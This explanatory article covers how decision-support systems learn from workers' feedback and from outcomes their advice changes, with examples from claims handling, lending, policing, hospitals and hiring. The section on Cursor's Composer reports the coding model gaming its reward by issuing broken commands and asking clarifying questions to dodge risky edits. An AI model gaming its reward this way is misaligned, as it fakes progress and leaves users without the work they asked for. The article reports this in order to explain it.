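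Detailed feedback takes time, however. At Airbnb, the median agent needed 1.3 minutes to compare two drafts, just under a minute to record and explain whether they had adopted one, 1.9 minutes to score the documents, and 1.6 minutes to flag missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues prefer medians because a few very long times raise the means to between 3.4 and 4.6 minutes. At 11 cases a day, the medians add up to about an hour per agent and the means to nearly three hours. The lower figure fits better with the finding that these agents kept pace with their colleagues, but an employer should measure the total before promising that feedback takes little time.

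The agents' statements did not always fit their actions. Reviewers who could not see the agents' labels found that an agent's stated decision to adopt or reject a draft matched the reply about 78% of the time. In one kind of mismatch, an agent rejected a draft for its formatting and then sent the customer a reply with the same formatting.

Combining agents' stated preferences with their actions improved both the model's helpfulness and the accuracy of its citations. Training on stated preferences alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the developers kept only the preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citation accuracy rose to 0.137.

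Zhao and colleagues also tested when to ask agents for feedback. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of agents' reports of missing knowledge made during the conversation, compared with 63.9% of those made afterwards. Waiting made little difference for the other questions, so an employer can ask them after the customer has an answer.

### The effort of correcting

In many workplaces, accepting a suggestion finishes the task and rejecting it creates more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that difference with 2,784 people in the US. Each participant checked ten greenhouse-gas figures, each against a table from a company report. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors among them, so they knew every right answer.

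They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure also had to supply the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of people would earn a £0.75 bonus. They then scored the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent found no difference. The extra work did change which errors participants corrected, and so what a later system could learn from them. If the claims office adds a form to every override, it should expect fewer overrides even if the advice has not improved. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions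 and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person judging it.

Neither the early errors nor the bonus made a meaningful difference, but attitudes to AI did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered a short survey on AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random and knew them for only 44% of the sample, so scepticism itself may not be the cause. Still, two teams using the same system could produce quite different corrections, and retraining on the more trusting team's records would preserve more of the system's errors.

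The type of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. A system trained on such corrections would learn least about the errors that take expertise to spot. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have made unaided.

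Correcting a system can also lower a worker's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. The effect of correcting did not appear when people adjusted lists of words that indicated a text's topic, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. If a claims office starts asking its handlers for detailed corrections, they may therefore trust the system's advice less, even if the advice has not changed.

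### Labels made with the answer in view

People who see a plausible answer before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much anchoring changes labels. They hired 410 online workers to tag extracts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccination in New York, with themes like mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each extract. Some worked unaided, some saw a list of tags suggested by a language model, and others saw the suggested tags already highlighted.

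A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when they could not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation, when they could. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's tags rose from 8% to 38% when the tags were already highlighted. Annotators took 54 seconds per extract without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident.

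Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that were correct with the share of the correct tags it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same in both comparisons, but it scored higher in the second because its suggestions had influenced the labels. The task was subjective, so the experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. A firm that tests its recommender against assisted decisions will likewise overstate the recommender's accuracy.

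*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found much less sign of anchoring among people labelling hate speech. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 with a model's hints and 0.57 on 500 new examples without them. If everyone had relied heavily on the same hints, agreement should have risen more. However, this is weak evidence, because the researchers did not compare the labels with the hints, and the annotators had already worked with hints before labelling without them.

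A better test collects two answers from the same person. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw a system's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. At most 13 of those 46 came from following wrong advice. In the other 33, the clinician had first given the same correct diagnosis as the system and then changed it. A hospital that stored only final diagnoses could not have distinguished these cases.

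The paired answers also show that a rejection can be a poor label. When clinicians disagreed with the recommendation and rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from users' reactions without anyone labelling its work by hand. The evidence is the company's own account, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (small units of text) from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline.

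Because this cycle is fast, Cursor can train each version almost entirely on reactions to that version rather than to an older one that behaved differently. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say they need large batches of data to make progress.

Cursor compared versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. As already described, users kept slightly more edits and sent slightly fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which might have made users less likely to complain, so the results can't be attributed to better code alone. The company's account does not give sample sizes or margins of error.

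The model began to issue broken commands because Cursor originally discarded examples that contained them, so a broken command in effect earned zero. If a good edit earned 1 point and a bad one lost 1, for example, attempting an edit with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.4 points on average. With this scoring, training would favour a broken command on any task where the model had less than an even chance of success. Counting broken commands as failures removed that advantage.

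It was harder to stop Composer from asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because a question is sometimes the right response and penalising every question would have encouraged the model to guess. Cursor's staff do not explain how they changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

In the simplified example of Tab's reward, showing nothing also earns zero. The developers want that result for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who has asked Composer to edit a file is still waiting for the edit.

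A claims recommender could develop a similar fault if it could withhold advice and the office rewarded it for adherence. It would learn to advise only on easy claims, and adherence would rise. The office should therefore track how often the system gives advice as well as how often handlers follow it.

### A procedure for the claims office

For every claim, the database should record which version of the system gave the advice, what it suggested, and whether the handler saw the suggestion before deciding. If the handler entered a decision before seeing the suggestion, the database should keep both that decision and the final one. Developers can then separate labels made without the system's advice from those made with it.

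Next, the office needs a steady supply of blind labels. Each week it could choose 50 of the 1,000 claims at random and hide the advice until the handler has entered a decision. The handler would then see the advice and could change the decision, as the clinicians did with the ear images. Investigators would check all 50 claims. After 12 weeks, the office would know the accuracy of the advice to within about 2.4 percentage points.

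The investigators are necessary because blind labels can be wrong. Suppose handlers are right on 93% of claims when working alone, and their errors are unrelated to the system's. Their answers before seeing the advice would match it on 84% of claims, although the advice is right on 90%. In ordinary work they agree with it on 92%. The increase includes both claims where the advice saves handlers from mistakes and claims where it leads them into new ones. Verified answers are needed to measure how much comes from each.

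Developers can also use the checked claims to decide how much weight corrections deserve. In the typical week, only 45 of the 80 overrides are right. If developers tripled the weight of overrides because they are rare and seem informative, they would also triple the influence of the 35 wrong ones. Estimating reliability separately for each type of claim is better. If 27 of 30 overrides on burst pipes were right, but only 18 of 50 on thefts, the developers could train on the burst-pipe corrections, treating each as about 90% likely to be right, and send the theft overrides to investigators. They would need several weeks of checks before relying on such small groups.

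Another kind of weighting deals with optional feedback. If handlers comment on half of the theft claims but a tenth of the burst-pipe claims, developers can count each theft comment twice and each burst-pipe comment ten times. Zhao and colleagues propose this kind of weighting but have not yet tested it. The weighting makes the comments more representative of the office's claims, but it does not correct mistaken comments.

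Automatic filtering has a similar limit. A filter can remove labels that contradict a worker's actions, but it is unlikely to catch an error that the worker and the system share. When Zhao and colleagues compared training with and without their filter on the same annotations, the filter raised the share of relevant documents found from 0.670 to 0.708, but the correctness of replies stayed at 0.880.

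Finally, the office should hold back any new version that fails a fixed test. Gong and colleagues screen each candidate on 19 cases based on faults their own staff had found, such as code inserted a line or two from the right place, which earlier benchmarks and live experiments had missed. The model they eventually released passed 18 of the 19, and they accepted the remaining fault because they judged its impact to be limited. That may have been reasonable, but a claims office should decide before the test which failures will block a release.

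A short list of known faults cannot measure overall accuracy, so the office also needs a larger set of verified claims. Suppose that, on this set, the new version corrects 12 of the old version's errors but makes 20 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The result is a poor reason to release the new version, though it does not prove that the new version is worse. Gong and colleagues likewise delay a release when their results are too uncertain to rule out harm.

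If the developers use the same claims to choose among dozens of candidates, the winner's score will be partly due to luck. They should keep a second set of verified claims out of both training and selection, and use it only to test the version they intend to release.

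## Learning from outcomes that the advice has changed

An employer can keep a recommender from copying workers' mistakes by training it on later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient recovered. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the suggestion, but the advice may have determined whether there was an outcome to record, or changed the outcome itself. A borrower who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, and a patient may recover because a warning led to treatment.

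### Loans that nobody made

In an invented example, a bank's recommender advises approval if it estimates at least a 75% chance of repayment. Of the five self-employed borrowers in the bank's records, three repaid, so the system estimates 60% and advises refusal. In fact, 85% of self-employed applicants would repay. If loan officers follow the advice, the bank turns away 100 such applicants a year, including 85 who would have repaid, and its records still show three repayments out of five. Five borrowers from a group this reliable would have a record this poor about one time in six by chance. A bank that sorts its customers into many small groups will probably shut out some reliable groups by chance.

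An estimate that is too high doesn't last. If the system estimated a 90% repayment rate for a group in which only 60% repay, the bank would lend to them, see about 40 defaults in the first 100 loans and correct the estimate. Selective labels therefore preserve estimates that are too low for the people a system rejects, while the bank's results on the loans it makes may look excellent.

Loan officers who override the advice supply some of the missing outcomes, but these are not a fair sample. Suppose only 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and officers approve ten whose businesses they know. Nine of the ten repay. The records now show 12 repayments out of 15, or 80%, so the retrained system would advise approving everyone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a complication beyond the missing outcomes, because a decision-maker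 such as a judge may use information that the algorithm never receives.

Retraining on approved applicants can lead to serious errors even when the advice changes nobody's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a case in which every applicant would repay. The lender scores applicants on one clue, which is positive for 10% of them and negative for the rest, and can give it any weight from zero to some maximum. The best weight is zero, because the clue doesn't help predict repayment. But a lender that starts with any positive weight approves only the 10% with a positive clue, all of whom repay, and a formula fitted to those loans gives the clue the maximum weight. The lender never sees a default that would count as evidence against that weight.

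As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender state the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each refused applicant. The lender then chooses the formula that does best under pessimistic assumptions within those ranges. They prove that the result of one such retraining can differ from the result with complete data by at most an amount proportional to the average width of the ranges, with approved applicants given a width of zero. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and can place each one's chance within a 30-point range, the average is 0.12. If it knows nothing about them, the average is 0.40. In their lending experiments, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee doesn't hold if an applicant's true chance lies outside the stated range.

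### Patrols that find crime where they look

The best-known loop of this kind comes from policing in the 2010s, when Los Angeles and other US cities used PredPol to predict where crime would occur. The program treated each crime as making others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks, and relied only on records of past incidents. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland and found that its predictions diverged from the estimated pattern of drug use.

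Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the result with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols A if it is red or B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The balls represent the crime records, so a district with more recorded crime gets more patrols.

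If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls alone determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 48% to A and 52% to B.

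This happens because a district's records depend on its patrols as well as its crime. If the urn holds n_A red balls for district A and n_B black balls for district B, and the districts' crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the next ball added is red with probability n_Aλ_A/(n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B). For the system to learn the true rates, that probability would have to be λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B).

A department can correct for this by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often officers go there. Suppose that both districts have a 10% crime rate, and that over 1,000 days an officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times. The officer records about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine from each, which correctly shows equal rates but loses 82 of the 100 records. The department could instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share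 of patrols, although a single crime recorded in a rarely visited district would then have a large effect on that district's estimate.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with Oakland data. Based on estimated drug use, 57% of patrols should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents and 43% to the area with the second most, but the uncorrected urn model sent all of them to the first. The corrected model settled near the right split. Filtering PredPol's inputs in the same way also brought its simulated patrols close to that split, although they still fluctuated considerably. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

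These results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. The researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If it does, the correction may fail. The correction also can't help with a place that nobody visits, because there are no records to keep or reweight.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

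In lending and policing, the advice determines which outcomes the employer can see, and in medicine it can also change whether a patient lives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's data cannot show whether it would now save such patients.

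A prediction can do harm in this way without any retraining. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts using a model to restrict the treatment to those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

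The invented numbers below illustrate what the results of an accuracy check would be. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
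|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die, and the model appears to have improved because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model's release, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which separates the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC cannot fall after release. The new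 policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a good validation score does not rule out harm.

In this setting, the same change in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on how doctors practiced before and which patients they treat now.

| Earlier practice | Patients treated after release | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
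|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers suggest using this check on models that a hospital has already released without a proper trial, and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones. Their proof does not cover models with many inputs or hospitals whose earlier treatment varied from patient to patient, so it leaves out most real cases. Still, their numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects produced harmful policies under which the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The way these policies use predictions is also realistic. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with poor prospects from futile treatment.

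Checking a model's calibration gives a different kind of warning. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match what happens, for example if half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after release has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed. In the radiotherapy example, survival in the fast-growing group falls from the predicted 50% to 20%, so the model is no longer calibrated. The hospital can infer that outcomes have changed, and should find out whether patients are better or worse off before it retrains the model to predict 20%.

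### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

A successful warning can also make a model look inaccurate. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose estimated risk of deterioration is above 30%. Of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents half of those cases, so only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

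| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of all deteriorations that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

If the developers retrain the model on the treated patients, it estimates their risk at 20%. Similar patients then fall below the threshold and go untreated, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate again. The next retraining raises the estimate back to 40%, and treatment resumes. A hospital that trained only on the latest data would keep switching between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

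Scotland has had to plan for this danger when updating SPARRA, a score that estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Health officials have used its third version since 2012–13, and general practitioners can look up the scores and offer extra care. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores. If those doctors had kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the fourth version would underestimate the risk for similar people, who could lose that extra care if it replaced the third.

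Keeping the old version would also mean missing some people who are later admitted. The 50,000 people ranked most at risk by the new version included about 4,000 more who went on to be admitted than the old version's top 50,000. Liley and colleagues therefore suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes the ranking and the percentages slightly less accurate. This is a sensible precaution for one update, but if every later version followed the same rule, scores would drift upwards and doctors would have more and more patients to follow up.

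The monitoring problem arises even if nobody retrains the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors' responses to alerts from a published model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. They varied how often an alert led to a treatment the patient would not otherwise have had, and how often that treatment prevented the bad outcome. As both approached 100%, the model's measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, which is far worse than guessing, although the model and its scores had not changed. The AUC fell because treatment had prevented most of the bad outcomes among flagged patients, so those that remained were mainly among patients with low scores. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would therefore switch it off when it was helping to prevent the most bad outcomes.

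Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model that predicts readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of their data, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. They note that this could mean better care or a less accurate model, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

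### Recording treatment and estimating its effect

To tell a false alarm from a warning that helped doctors prevent harm, a hospital must record the model's advice and what treatment followed and when. Recording this takes staff time.

Ansari and colleagues warn that simply adding treatment to the model's inputs could make its estimates for treated patients even less accurate. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a model trained on ordinary records may associate treatment with a higher risk.

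A better model would estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. For the flagged patients above, the estimates would be 20% with treatment and 40% without, and both would remain correct after doctors acted on them. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. Ideally the estimates come from randomised trials. Otherwise, the developers must record and adjust for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and they can never be sure that they have.

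The records must also contain comparable patients who did and did not receive treatment, a condition called overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relies on overlap for its exact estimates, and also assumes that the recorded facts account for who was selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption, because the cases that every expert would reject never receive a label. A successful recommender can also destroy overlap. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the hospital will soon have no recent evidence of what happens to such patients without treatment.

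A hospital can correct its monitoring figures if it has a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect. Ansari and colleagues calculate the share of alerts that were right as P(D|A) − CE/P(A). P(D|A) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorated, P(A) is the share of all patients flagged, and CE is the change the model caused in the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, warnings reduced deteriorations from 50 to 30 per 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The corrected figure is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, which is the true value.

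The correction tracked the true figures closely in simulations with a million patients, but those simulations met its assumptions. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. Its accuracy also depends on the estimated effect of treatment. A hospital that thought treatment saved 10 flagged patients in 100, when it saved 20, would calculate that 30% of the alerts were right instead of 40%.

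### A group decided without the advice

The most direct evidence comes from a holdout group, a set of cases in which workers decide without the recommender. Because these cases are chosen at random, a difference in outcomes between them and the other cases shows the effect of the advice, including any effect of workers ignoring it.

Collecting this evidence can harm patients. In the hospital example, suppose that doctors would treat none of the flagged patients without the warning. Estimating the untreated risk to within 10 percentage points would require withholding the warning for about 90 patients, and about 18 of them would suffer a deterioration that the warning would have prevented. Estimating it to within five points would require about 370 patients, with about 74 preventable deteriorations. If doctors would have spotted and treated many of these patients without the warning, fewer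 would be harmed, but the comparison would measure the benefit of the warning and not the full effect of treatment.

Hospitals can also randomise whole wards or teams of doctors, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of whether using a model is safe. This stops a doctor from applying what the model suggested for one patient to a held-out patient. But such a trial can take years to plan, run and publish. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that patients and medical practice may have changed enough by then that the model needs updating and retesting.

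For the bank, a holdout means approving some applicants whom the system would refuse. If it lends to 20 of the 100 self-employed applicants, chosen at random, about 17 will repay. Adding the old records gives 20 repayments out of 25, or 80%, which is enough for the system to start recommending such loans. The bank has lost money on three loans and gained a group of customers. If the true rate had been 60%, it would have lost money on eight loans and learned that its caution was justified.

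### Exploration in hiring

Choosing uncertain cases at random is wasteful if the employer would learn more from some than from others. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a more selective method on 88,666 job applications to a large US company between 2016 and 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, so it never learned how those applicants would have done at interview. It hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

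The researchers compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. A conventional one picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring one added a bonus for uncertainty to that estimate, and the bonus was larger for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% with an uncertainty of one percentage point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of four. The exploring algorithm adds 1.96 times the uncertainty to each estimate, giving scores of about 14% and 18%, so it picks the second applicant. As the company interviews more people like that applicant, the bonus shrinks and the estimate matters more.

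| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

On these estimates, the exploring algorithm led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional one, but both did far better than the recruiters. The difference between the algorithms disappeared by the end of the period, although the estimates were noisy. A version of the exploring algorithm without access to race, ethnicity or gender chose a group that was 14% Black or Hispanic, and the estimated share hired fell slightly. This result matters to employers who may not legally use such information.

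Li and colleagues used old records, so their algorithms never decided who was interviewed. To estimate how the applicants picked by the algorithms would have done, they gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those picks. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. That is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised details as the data contained.

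The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not screening out weak applicants using information missing from the data. Among borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would have interviewed, the company hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This comparison depends less on assumptions about what recruiters could see, but the difference could be due to chance because the standard errors are large. The evidence for a large improvement therefore comes mainly from the reweighted estimates.

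Neither algorithm visibly learned during the 16 months of testing. The researchers could add an outcome to the training data only when the company had interviewed the applicant. In a simulation, they steadily raised the quality of applicants from one group until all of them would be hired. The exploring algorithm detected the change sooner because it was already choosing more people from that group. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of a group's applicants, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

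The outcome in the study is also a human judgement, since "hired" means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings of their work. An employer that wants better employees, and not just more successful interviews, would have to wait for those ratings and would have far fewer of them than hiring outcomes.

A live system would need the recruiters' cooperation. The employer learns nothing from an exploratory suggestion if the recruiter rejects it, and recruiters have reason to reject a candidate who looks less likely to succeed. The employer should mark such suggestions as exploratory, explain their purpose, and leave them out of any measure of the recruiter's performance.

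### When withholding advice is acceptable

Exploration in hiring gives an interview to someone who would otherwise have been rejected, but another applicant loses a place. An exploratory loan gives the borrower an opportunity but can leave them with a debt they can't repay. A medical holdout may deprive a patient of a useful warning, so it needs a stronger justification.

Withholding the advice is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether it helps. Releasing an untested model to every doctor is also an experiment on patients, but without a comparison group. Withholding becomes harder to defend once a trial has shown a benefit and doctors rely on the tool. Ansari and colleagues object that a permanent holdout could then put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. They prefer to estimate the treatment's effect once and use that estimate to correct later figures, since the effect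 often stays the same. That is reasonable for an established drug, but less so for a treatment such as ECMO that is still improving.

A hospital can limit the harm by confining the holdout to patients near the treatment threshold, where the benefit of treatment is most in doubt, although it will then learn little about patients at very high risk. Doctors must remain free to treat anyone they are worried about. An independent committee should set the size of the holdout in advance and stop the trial if held-out patients do clearly worse. For a condition such as septic shock, where patients can die within hours of a missed warning and a trial has already shown that the alerts save lives, better monitoring figures would not justify hiding the alerts.

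The best time to measure a system's effect is often while it is being installed. A hospital group that can install a new system in only a few wards each month can choose the order of the wards at random, then compare outcomes in the wards that have it with outcomes in those still waiting. No patient goes without the advice for longer than the installation would have required anyway.

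## Deciding when workers may overrule the system

An employer that has checked its workers and its recommender against verified answers still has to decide who has the final say when the two disagree. Workers who can overrule the system will correct some of its errors and replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. The balance of corrections and new errors varies between jobs, and between people doing the same job.

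### What an override is worth

In a typical week, the claims handlers override the system 80 times, correcting 45 errors and changing 35 right decisions to wrong ones, a net gain of 10 right decisions. If the errors they correct and the errors they introduce are equally serious, overrides are worthwhile when more than half of them are right, and 56% of the handlers' overrides are.

A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that competent workers dispute. The advice was right on 90% of all claims, but on only 35 (44%) of the 80 claims where handlers departed from it. Requiring handlers to be 90% sure before departing from the advice, on the grounds that it is right 90% of the time, is therefore too strict.

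Paying a fraudulent claim rarely costs the office the same as investigating a sound one. Let F be the loss from the first mistake and I the cost of the second. A handler who pays a claim against advice to investigate saves I if the claim is sound and loses F if it is fraudulent. If a share q of these overrides is right, they break even when qI = (1 − q)F, which gives q = F/(F + I). When handlers investigate against advice to pay, the break-even share is I/(F + I).

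Suppose that F is £1,500 and I is £300, and that the week's 80 overrides divide as follows.

| Override | Right | Wrong | Share that must be right | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler pays, advice was to investigate | 30 | 20 | 83% | −£21,000 |
| Handler investigates, advice was to pay | 15 | 15 | 17% | +£18,000 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | | −£3,000 |

The office makes ten more correct decisions but loses £3,000. The overrides that lose money are right more often than the others, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would restrict the wrong group. On these figures, handlers should be free to send any claim to an investigator but should get a second opinion before paying one the system has flagged.

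The answer depends on what the office counts as a cost. An honest customer whose claim is investigated has to wait for the money. If the office valued that wait at £700, the cost of an investigation, I, would rise to £1,000. Overrides in favour of paying would then need to be right 60% of the time, and they are.

### Overrides in hiring and bail

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid to train recruits, but half of those whose jobs had ended left within 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Sites adopted the test at different times, which allowed the researchers to estimate that it lengthened the average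 stay by about a quarter.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. The 445 managers made, on average, 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same site, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The researchers found no sign that these hires made up for their shorter stays with higher hourly output, though they had output figures for only a quarter of hires.

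Nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also lack job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. If managers had seen something special in the red applicants, those recruits should have stayed longer than the people passed over for them.

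Bail decisions are harder to judge because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, a problem called selective labels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

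A judge may override the algorithm simply because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers intended. To control for that preference, Angelova and colleagues compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. Judges had detained some of the defendants the algorithm would have released, so their behaviour on release was unknown. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

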